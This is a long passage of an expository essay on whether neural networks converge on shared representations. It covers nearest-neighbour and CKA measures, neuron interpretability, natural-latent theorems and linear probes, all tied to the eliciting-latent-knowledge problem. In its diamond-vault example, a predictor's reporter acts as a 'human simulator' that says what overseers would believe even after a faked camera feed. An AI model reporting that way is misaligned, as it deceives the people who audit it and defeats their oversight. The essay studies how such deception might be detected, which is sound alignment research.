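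Koepke and colleagues use a photograph of a car to explain why agreement fell. Both models may pick the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the score expected by chance with ten neighbours among 15 million items, so the models clearly share something. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, agreement held steady, which suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Agreement had also risen with language ability, but this rise levelled off for recent language models.

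Other measures have a problem with chance agreement. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' complete tables of similarities between inputs. If the two representations are unrelated random numbers with $d$ independent dimensions each, the usual linear version of CKA on $n$ inputs comes to about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs and activations that vary equally in all directions, the chance level of similarity is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so their chance level is usually lower, but wider models can still score as more similar when they aren't. Deeper models also score higher by chance, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match, and deeper models have more pairs.

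In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects. They shuffled which caption went with which image, repeated the whole search over layers, and counted only agreement above the level that shuffled data rarely reached. They checked how closely agreement tracked language ability across 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after the best rotation. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on global structure or the distances themselves.

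*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that this conclusion mixes two differences between the measures. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. To separate these differences, the paper introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connects all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links two models share. Overlap between the trees was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size, like neighbour overlap.

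They then gave each shared link or neighbour pair less weight if the two models disagreed about its length:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_A - \log \tilde D_B|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tilde D_A$ and $\tilde D_B$ are the lengths in the two models, adjusted for overall scale. At $\tau = 0.1$, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. Only 39% of the neighbour agreement and 35% of the tree agreement remained at this setting. A stricter test inevitably lowers agreement somewhat, but the increase in agreement with model size also weakened. Models therefore seem to agree much more on which inputs belong together, locally and globally, than on how far apart they are. The trees used the same 1,024 items as the original study, so this agreement may also be coarse.

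Language models agree with each other more than with vision models. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gave ten language models the same texts and measured how far apart each model's next-token distributions were for every pair of texts. On average, two models' rankings of these distances had a correlation of 0.88. For distances between activations in a middle layer, the correlation was 0.62. Models that predict well should agree in their outputs, and Picozzi proves a bound of this kind. The agreement between activations is more informative here, because re-encoding can distort distances between activations without changing the outputs. The outputs therefore did not require even that much agreement, so training must have produced it.

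Each of these measures ignores some differences by design.

| Measure | What it compares | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities between inputs | Rotation and overall scale |
| Procrustes distance | Positions after the best rotation | Rotation |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest | Rotation, and any distortion that keeps the same neighbours |
| Spanning-tree overlap | Which links connect all the inputs | Rotation, and any distortion that keeps the same links |
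| Distances between outputs | Next-token distributions | Any re-encoding of internal variables |

An average score can also miss differences on rare inputs. Among 1,024 inputs, a single faked camera feed contributes less than 0.1% of a neighbour score directly, so two models could represent it quite differently with little effect on the score. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects, on philosophical grounds, that correlation between models does not establish what they represent.

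### Do the same axes recur?

Because all five measures ignore rotation, none can show whether training settles on particular axes. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested whether it does in 12 language models (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, 2026). They studied the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They used one set of sentences to match each coordinate in one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on other sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's axes.

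The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference was small but positive for all 12 pairs of models, so the axes are not wholly arbitrary. Two copies of the same model trained from different seeds matched better, at 0.30, and rotation reduced their correlation by about as much. A rotation chosen to maximise the match gave a far better match than the original axes.

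The original axes also matched linguistic features and human brain responses slightly better than random axes did. Correlations with brain scans of people reading the same sentences were 0.065 and 0.071 in two experiments, and rotation reduced them to 0.054 and 0.052. Linear readouts of linguistic features put more of their weight on a few coordinates in the original axes than in random ones.

Most of the original axes' advantage develops during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models with different seeds at 29 stages of training and five model sizes. The advantage averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end. The residual stream has no nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately, so the architecture doesn't explain the advantage the way a ReLU would. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be responsible,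 perhaps by letting some coordinates take most of their input from a few units elsewhere in the network.

Those units, which researchers usually call a language model's neurons, belong to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each token separately between attention steps. A nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the architecture makes the neurons' axes special. Each neuron could still represent a mixture of concepts, though, and for years most interpretability researchers expected that. The main explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A network could do this in many almost equally good ways, so the mixture in any one neuron would be largely arbitrary.

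In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view came from misread evidence. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the data and model size the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

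In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Preliminary audits classified about 90% of poles as having one main job, about 7% as having two related jobs, and 2% to 4% as not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures seem to grow from a single concept. For example, one neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Cammarata says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

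The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on such judgments. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model's expert layers on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This was an easy test, because the comparison was with random text.

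A few weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share rises from about 8% to about 18% under their own rule when the count includes a part of the network that is always active. Individual neurons may still have clear roles, but explaining a prediction requires accounting for very many of them.

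In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output. They describe a neuron that responds both to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved it to most other layers. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually meant changing many neurons, though most of these represented related concepts. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training.

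Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, and those directions can vary with the random seed. Using neurons avoids that extra source of ambiguity.

This is good evidence that a model's own neurons are a better starting point than random directions. But it mostly concerns neurons within one trained model, and a neuron can be easy to describe even if no other training run produces it. De Varda and colleagues cite a result by Yamins and Nayebi that gives some theoretical reason to expect the same neurons to recur across training runs. According to that result, convergence between networks trained on the same hard task extends to single units where a nonlinearity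 acts on each unit separately.

Neurons that each mainly represent one thing also do not resolve reporter ambiguity, since a network could have one such neuron for $D$ and another for $S$.

### The same picture from differently organised networks

Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi (2024) show in *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity through Identifiability* that a nearly optimal loss does not guarantee that trained networks' representations agree. When they do agree, their similar training might also be much of the reason.

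*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares networks whose outputs match but whose training processes differ. Each is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so it draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing which ones to mutate next. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

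For one picture, a skull, the evolved network's hidden units reflected the image's left–right symmetry, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye without altering the rest. The trained network produced almost the same skull, but its hidden units were irregular patchworks, and changing one weight distorted several parts at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled because the network computes a single regularity in disconnected pieces, and parts that should be independent affect each other.

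These networks are tiny and each learned one picture, so they don't show how often large models are organised this way. How far the mouth is open also doesn't vary between inputs, unlike the diamond's location in the vault. The experiment concerns how the weights organise a computation, which a probe on the activations would not measure directly. But it shows that gradient descent can fail to produce the organisation people would find most natural, even when a network with that organisation draws the same picture.

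Nearly all the networks in the convergence studies learned by gradient descent, and the language models learned from overlapping kinds of text. Their agreement is therefore evidence that representations are reproducible under similar training. This is useful in practice. A linear probe that Picozzi trained for eight semantic categories on one language model was 72% accurate on that model and 66% accurate on others, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But agreement doesn't show whether the shared structure contains the variables that generated the data, or the concepts that people use. Similarly, everyone who fits a straight line to $y = x^2$ gets the same line, even though the relationship isn't linear. To infer from agreement between models that they also agree with people, we would need a reason to think that the world itself favours certain concepts, which theories of natural latents are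 meant to provide.

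## Would shared natural abstractions solve the translation problem?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the idea that very different minds studying the world arrive at roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, divides it into three claims. First, for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much shorter than a full description of the system. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Third, many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, learn and use approximately the same summaries. If all three are true, an AI system that predicts the world well will already represent the things people care about, which Wentworth argues would make alignment far simpler.

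*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates this hypothesis from a second one about how to describe natural abstractions mathematically. The distinction matters because there are now theorems about which concepts must translate between minds, but they don't show that human concepts meet the theorems' conditions.

### Concepts that have to translate

The main theorems come from *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree on the joint distribution of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as measurements in two places or at two times, but may disagree about other observables. Alice explains $X_1$ and $X_2$ with a latent variable $\Lambda_A$, and Bob explains them with a different one, $\Lambda_B$. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure, without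 knowing how Bob's model works, that $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$.

The theorems use two properties. A latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if they are independent once we know its value:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

For example, if a die has an unknown bias, seeing many early sixes makes later sixes more likely, but the rolls are independent once the bias is known. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate in this way because a good model should explain why its observables are related.

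A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

In a photograph of a bicycle, its colour is roughly redundant because we can read it from any small patch of the bicycle's frame. A natural latent both mediates and is redundant.

The central result is that any mediating latent determines any redundant one. Suppose Bob's latent mediates, Alice's is redundant, and Bob's has the value $\lambda$. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But they are also always equal, because both are Alice's latent. If Alice's latent takes some value with probability $p$ given $\lambda$, the probability that both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ take that value is $p^2$ by independence and $p$ by equality. So $p = p^2$, and $p$ must be 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's.

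So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's. Bob's latent only has to mediate, not be natural, so it can contain any amount of extra information in any encoding.

The converse also holds. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever permitted latent he uses. Bob could use $\Lambda_B = X_1$, remembering the first observation and predicting the second from it. This latent mediates, because once we know $X_1$, it has no remaining uncertainty that could depend on $X_2$. So $X_1$ alone must determine Alice's latent. Bob could equally use $\Lambda_B = X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must determine it too. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and only natural latents carry the guarantee. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

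For translation, Alice is a person and Bob is a predictor. If the human concept is a natural latent and the predictor's internal variables mediate between the parts of the data, a correct translation exists no matter how the predictor encodes those variables. As noted earlier, good predictions alone do not guarantee that a model's state contains a given fact, and this result partly fills that gap.

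*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the result to a neural network trained on the rolls of a biased die. If some of the network's activations mediate between the first 100 rolls and the next 100, they must encode the bias, though they may encode other things too. If activations can instead be estimated from either batch of rolls alone, the bias must determine them, but they may capture only part of it, such as how often the die shows a 1 or a 2. Activations with both properties carry the same information as the bias. These results are only approximate, since 100 rolls do not determine a die's bias exactly.

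### Temperature and a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed box. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ describe all the molecules in two well-separated regions. We can measure the temperature from either region, so it is redundant. In a simple gas at 300 kelvin, a region with a trillion molecules determines the temperature to within about 0.0002 kelvin. Once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing about the molecules in one region from the exact motion of those in the other, so the temperature also mediates.

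*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of this research, explains why any mind would need this concept. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If every collision made it ten times larger, an uncertainty of one part in a trillion would grow as large as the velocity itself after 12 collisions. Soon the only useful information left is the number of molecules, the volume of the box, and quantities that collisions conserve, such as the total energy. A superintelligence would face the same limit, because it could not measure the starting velocities perfectly either. Wentworth calls this a "territory-first" argument because it depends on the physics of the gas and very little on the mind observing it.

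Natural latents in practice are almost always approximate, so the theorems need to allow for error. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the information that $X_1$ still gives about $X_2$ when we know $\Lambda$. Let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that can remain after seeing only one of the observables. Then

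$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where the left-hand side is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains when we know $\Lambda$.

They work this out for a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}} = 0$. The redundant variable is whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The first batch determines this exactly, and the second nearly does. About 99.9% of batches have a majority of heads if the chance of heads is 0.55, but only about 74% do if it is 0.51, in which case two batches often disagree. Averaged over all possible biases, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12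 bits of uncertainty about that majority. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is about three times too high, but it is still informative, unlike Nelson and colleagues' bound for middle layers.

The redundant variable in this example is the majority, not the bias, because a thousand tosses leave the bias uncertain by a percentage point or two and so neither batch determines it exactly. Coarse questions, such as which side has the majority, are often easier to translate than fine ones, such as what the exact bias is.

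### What the guarantee leaves out

Many familiar situations have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the general rule that one exists for two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and the observables are independent given that shared value. Suppose a camera and a scale each report whether the diamond is on its pedestal, and each is independently wrong 1% of the time. The diamond's presence mediates perfectly between the two reports. But any combination of reports can occur, so a function of the camera's report can always equal a function of the scale's report only if both functions are constant. A constant can't account for the reports' usual agreement, so this case has no exact natural latent.

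The diamond's presence is still an approximate natural latent here. If the diamond is equally likely to be present or absent, each report leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it is there. Combining many readings into each observable would reduce this uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observables, because their bound gets worse as the number of observables increases.

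The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into observables. Suppose $X_1 = (T, a)$ and $X_2 = (T, b)$, where $T$ is a temperature and $a$ and $b$ are unrelated local details. Then $T$ is a natural latent. If another agent sorts the same data into $Y_1 = T$ and $Y_2 = (a, b)$, the two parts are independent and the only natural latent is a constant, so the temperature is no longer a natural latent.

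Wentworth answers that physics strongly favours one way of dividing the world into variables. Influences travel locally, so it makes sense to use small regions of space and time, and it would be strange to use variables that blend the states of five distant regions. This argument is persuasive for a robot with sensors in particular places, but less so in general, because physicists often describe a set of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, which blends distant parts. A language model's observations are words, and dividing space into regions does not tell us how to divide a text.

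Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translating function exists. Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of $X_1$. It would still mediate, and Alice's latent would still be a function of it, but nobody without the key could find that function in practice. Bob's latent could also be $X_1$ itself, perhaps an hour of raw video, and the function would then have to recognise a diamond directly from the footage.

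Two natural latents also match only up to an arbitrary invertible map, the loosest of the classes in the first section. The theorem identifies what information the two agents share, but it doesn't reduce the ambiguity in how they encode it. *The Plan* lists this among the open problems: natural latents explain much about which information a system must pass around, but much less about how to represent it. The theorem also doesn't match words to latents. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latents, and which parts of the world those latents are defined over.

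### Does the world choose the concepts, or do the minds?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that theories can make exactly the same testable predictions while differing radically in internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell accept this as the problem they have to solve, and their theorem solves part of it. It shows that if rival theories explain the relationship between two observables, each must contain any natural latent of that pair. The theories can still differ in everything else they contain, and in how they encode the natural latents.

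There is good evidence that different learners converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out most possible meanings before they hear the word. Neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret, and engineers can often merge parts of separately trained networks. But this evidence doesn't show why concepts converge. Babies share a brain design as well as a world, and current networks share training methods and much of their data, so the convergence may not come from the world alone.

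*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay from 2024, argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". A system with unlimited memory may not need concepts at all, because it can store the right response to every situation. Goals also affect which concepts are useful. In the essay's example, two agents can flip the pixels on a board of 36, each black or white. One agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other's goal is a white rim and a black centre. The first has a use for the concept "top half" and the second for "outer rim", although they see the same board and have the same limited memory.

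In the discussion of the essay, Wentworth agreed that the environments must be similar but rejected most of the other conditions. He argued that different senses slow convergence but don't prevent it. People cannot see radio waves or infrared light, for example, but came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. He thought the hypothesis would be refuted most clearly, or nearly so, if systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge, as long as those goals and constraints reward general-purpose ability and the systems achieve it. The hypothesis is that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that weaker agents use some of them while highly capable agents use nearly all. An agent could avoid them by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

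This reply makes the hypothesis testable, but harder to test now, because any failure to converge might only mean that a system is not yet capable enough. The pixel game also shows a gap between the hypothesis and the mathematics. If each pixel starts black or white at random, any two parts of the board are independent, so the starting board has no natural latent except a constant. Both agents still have good reason to use concepts, but these come from what the agents want, and the theorems do not cover them.

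*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a middle position, comparing shared concepts to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies despite very different ancestors, because they faced similar pressures in similar surroundings. On this view, convergence is real and useful, but it may not hold when the architecture or training changes.

The training data make this weaker claim easier to defend than the original one. People took the photographs and wrote the text that current models learn from, choosing subjects that interested them and using cameras built to record the light that human eyes can see. A vision model and a language model that both learn about cars may have found a natural feature of the world or only what people notice about cars. Satellite images and medical scans broaden the data, but people also designed those instruments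 and decided where to point them. A model trained only on simulations of folding proteins might develop concepts with no human counterpart.

The cause of convergence may not matter much to someone auditing a current model. If training on human records produces human-like concepts, the model contains them for an auditor to find. But the expectation of finding them then depends on how developers train models, and developers could change that, for instance by letting a system gather its own data through experiments.

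Physics offers less support than the gas example suggests. A gas of molecules and a box full of light both have temperatures, but their constituents are different, and no single microscopic quantity is the temperature in both. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to each system separately. But the human word "temperature" then covers many natural latents, and the theorem does not explain why they belong together. To define quantities such as entropy, physicists also have to decide which microscopic states to count as the same, which in the theorem's terms means choosing the observables. Different choices can lead to different large-scale variables.

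Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept will survive into future theories. This check requires the old and new theories to agree about the relevant observables. Where general relativity and Newton's theory of gravity nearly agree, Newton's concepts may carry over approximately. Elsewhere the match is looser. For example, mass in Newton's theory is conserved and adds up when objects combine, but no single quantity in relativity behaves in quite the same way. To state precisely how Newton's theory emerges as a limit of Einstein's, physicists first had to rewrite it in a geometric form that Newton never used.

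### Concepts that people care about

The second claim in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* is that human concepts are the natural ones. One critic in the discussion of *The Plan* challenged this more directly, arguing that love, humour and perhaps consciousness depend on how human minds are built, so they may be natural for people but not for an AI system. Others doubted that any short formula could capture what makes a concept good, because so many things go into it.

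*Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that everyday concepts are more complicated than single natural latents. Words such as "car", "tree" and "rolling" probably require several latents that satisfy different conditions over different variables. For instance, "tree" refers to a cluster of similar objects, while a particular tree is one object that persists through time. Wentworth and Lorell have extended the approach to some cases of this kind, but *The Plan* describes the next major step as still unknown. The theorems are therefore a foundation for a theory of human concepts that is still mostly undeveloped.

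A good reply to the worry about love and humour is that people are part of the environment an AI system has to predict. In the pixel game, if both agents play on the same board, each has to learn the other's concepts to predict the other's moves, so "outer rim" becomes useful even to an agent that cares only about the top half. Similarly, a model that predicts human conversation needs some representation of what people find funny, even if it has no other use for the concept.

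But in this reply, the model learns what people call funny, which *Why Care About Natural Latents?* would describe as a "quoted" human concept. The difference between what is funny and what people call funny may be small. For the diamond, the quoted concept is what people would call "the diamond is in the vault", and a reporter that uses it is a human simulator.

### The diamond, the picture and the owner's belief

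In a fully convergent world, a predictor would have natural concepts of the diamond's presence, what the camera shows, and what the owner believes. Each is roughly redundant over some part of the world and roughly explains the relationships within that part.

| Variable | Observables that each reveal it | Value after a thief fakes the feed and takes the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is there | The weight on the pedestal, and the light a stone there scatters | No |
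| What the camera shows | The footage in each of two successive minutes | Diamond on pedestal |
| What the owner believes | What the owner says, and what the owner does | Diamond is there |

The owner's belief is a particularly good candidate for a natural abstraction because it explains both what the owner says and what the owner does. Someone who thinks the diamond is safe will say so and will not call the police. A model trained on human behaviour would benefit from representing that belief. Convergence therefore does not rule out the human simulator, and it may even make one easier to build.

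The theorem doesn't help with the diamond if the observables are pieces of footage. A natural latent is a function of each observable alone, so one defined over footage can depend only on footage. If the fake footage is perfect, the latent has the same value whether or not the diamond is there. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the predictor represents the theft, and a human simulator could report any such latent as well as a direct translator could.

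We could choose other observables, such as the weight on the pedestal and the light from the stone, but then the two agents would not always make the same predictions, which they are required to do. For a plan that nobody understands, the owner expects the scale to show the diamond's weight and the predictor expects it not to, though they still agree on the footage. In the discussion of *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, one reader raised a similar concern about deception. An earlier reply there correctly points out that the agents need to agree only about some part of the world and can learn from different sources, but eliciting latent knowledge concerns the part where they disagree.

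Averaging over all plans, including ordinary ones, brings the owner and the predictor close to agreement, but it also gives the theft almost no weight. Suppose the camera is wrong about the diamond in one case out of 1,000. Then someone who knows what the camera shows has at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, less than a tenth of the error the theorem allowed in the coin example. By this standard, "the camera shows a diamond" is an excellent translation of "the diamond is there".

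Convergence would still make the problem smaller. If Wentworth is right that natural abstractions form a discrete set, people would have only a short list of reporters to compare, as they would if they recovered the true variables. An auditor might also use the table to tell the candidates apart without labels from tampered cases, by checking which observables each candidate explains. The diamond's presence is natural over physical measurements in the room, while the owner's belief is natural over the owner's words and actions. This check would work only if the predictor models some measurements that the thief can't fake, and if the auditor can find the candidates among the predictor's activations, which depends on how networks store such variables.

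## If a concept can be read off linearly, does the choice of basis still matter?

An auditor looking for "the diamond is there" in a predictor's activations would probably start with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant and reads the answer from the result. This practice rests on the linear representation hypothesis, whose best-known form is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from 2 in 2022.

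Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Experiments have already refuted the strong version. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one concept at a time. Choose a model, a layer with activations $z(x)$, a concept with value $y(x)$, and a distribution of inputs $x$. The layer linearly represents the concept if some weights $W$ and constants $b$ keep the average error $\ell$ within a chosen tolerance:

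$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(W z(x) + b,\; y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

### What a linear probe can undo

Like the linear reporters discussed earlier, a linear probe can adjust its weights to compensate for any invertible linear re-encoding, so whether a concept can be read off linearly does not depend on the basis. For example, the code $(2d+c,\; d+c)$ maps the state $d = 3$, $c = 1$ to $(7, 4)$, and the weights $(-1, 2)$ still recover the camera discrepancy, $c = -7 + 8 = 1$.

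A nonlinear re-encoding can make it impossible to read off the same concept linearly. This time, let $D$ be $+1$ if the diamond is there and $-1$ otherwise, and let $S$ be $+1$ if the camera shows a diamond and $-1$ otherwise. One predictor stores $(D, S)$, and another stores $(S, R)$, where $R$ is $+1$ if the camera is right about the diamond and $-1$ otherwise. Each pair determines the other, because $D = SR$ and $R = DS$.

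| What happens | $S$ | $R$ | $D = SR$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals anything | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| A thief fakes the feed, then takes the diamond | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| The diamond is there, but the camera shows an empty pedestal | $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |

A probe on $(D, S)$ can read the first number, but no linear probe on $(S, R)$ gets all four cases right. Suppose $aS + bR + k$ were positive whenever the diamond is there and negative whenever it is not. The diamond is there in the first and last rows, and their scores add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be positive. It is not there in the two middle rows, and their scores also add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be negative, which is a contradiction.

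If the last case never happens, the probe $S + R - 1$ works, since it gives $+1$ in the first row and $-1$ in the next two. Whether the diamond is linearly readable therefore depends on which inputs the auditor includes, so the definition has to specify a distribution.

Nanda and co-workers studied a very similar case, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while those trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. A piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, just as $D$ depends on both $S$ and $R$. The activations did encode the board, but the first probes failed because the researchers had trained them to detect the wrong human concept. A nonlinear probe could combine the two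 facts to recover the colour, but with no limit on its complexity it could also compute things that the model never does.

### Models that make identical predictions

A linear probe would deal with all of the encoding ambiguity if any two models with the same predictions differed only by a linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that this is true of the last hidden layer under one condition. Their theorem covers models that turn this layer's activations $\eta(x)$ into probabilities with a softmax:

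$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\eta(x)\cdot t(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\eta(x)\cdot t(y')\big)},$$

where $t(y)$ is the output vector for token $y$. The sum cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, which is what makes the short proof given earlier work. For two models with identical predictions, that proof gives $\eta'(x) = M\eta(x)$ for some invertible matrix $M$.

Roeder and colleagues call this condition diversity. It requires the differences between output vectors to span the whole layer, which takes at least $n+1$ tokens for a layer with $n$ dimensions. Language models have many more tokens than this. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. A yes-or-no classifier with a ten-dimensional layer fails the condition because its two output vectors have only one difference. Its predictions determine the layer's activations along one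 direction and leave the other nine dimensions free.

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained models follow the theorem by comparing GPT-2 models of four sizes on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last-layer representations were much closer to linear maps of each other than those from three earlier layers were. In smaller experiments with image models, the match improved with more data and wider networks. These results fit the theorem, but it does not strictly apply to the four language models because they differ in width and do not make identical predictions.

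Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, removed both the diversity condition and the requirement that the models have equally wide layers. They then asked which linear properties all models with the same predictions must share. Their main property concerns a text $s$ followed by a question $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if its activations after reading both are a linear function, plus a constant, of its activations after reading the text alone:

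$$\eta(sq) = A_q\,\eta(s) + a_q.$$

When this holds, a linear probe on $\eta(s)$ can predict the model's answer before anyone asks the question, because the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are linear in $\eta(sq)$.

If the diversity condition holds and the layers are equally wide, it takes one line to show that other models share this property. A second model with the same predictions has $\eta' = M\eta$, so

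$$\eta'(sq) = M A_q M^{-1}\,\eta'(s) + M a_q.$$

The matrix has changed, but the relation is still linear. The same argument works in reverse, so if one model with these predictions has the property, they all do.

Without diversity, some components of the activations may have no effect on the token probabilities, so models with the same predictions can differ freely in those components. The theorem that Marconato and colleagues prove for this case therefore applies only to properties that depend entirely on components that do affect the output. Similarly, if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, the parallel carries over to another model with the same predictions only within the components that affect the output.

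Yet researchers often see such parallels when they plot the directions in which the whole representation varies most. If the components that don't affect the output varied a lot, they would dominate these plots and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues infer that something beyond the predictions, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, selects among the equivalent models. This fits the earlier evidence that training produces more agreement than the outputs require.

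In this theorem, the concept is the model's own answer to a question. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" whenever the camera shows a diamond. If the model represents the question linearly, a probe can read that answer in every equivalent model, but the probe is a human simulator in all of them.

The theorems also cover only the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that probes and interventions usually work best in the middle layers, for reasons nobody has explained, and that no comparable theory covers those layers.

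### Models that make nearly identical predictions

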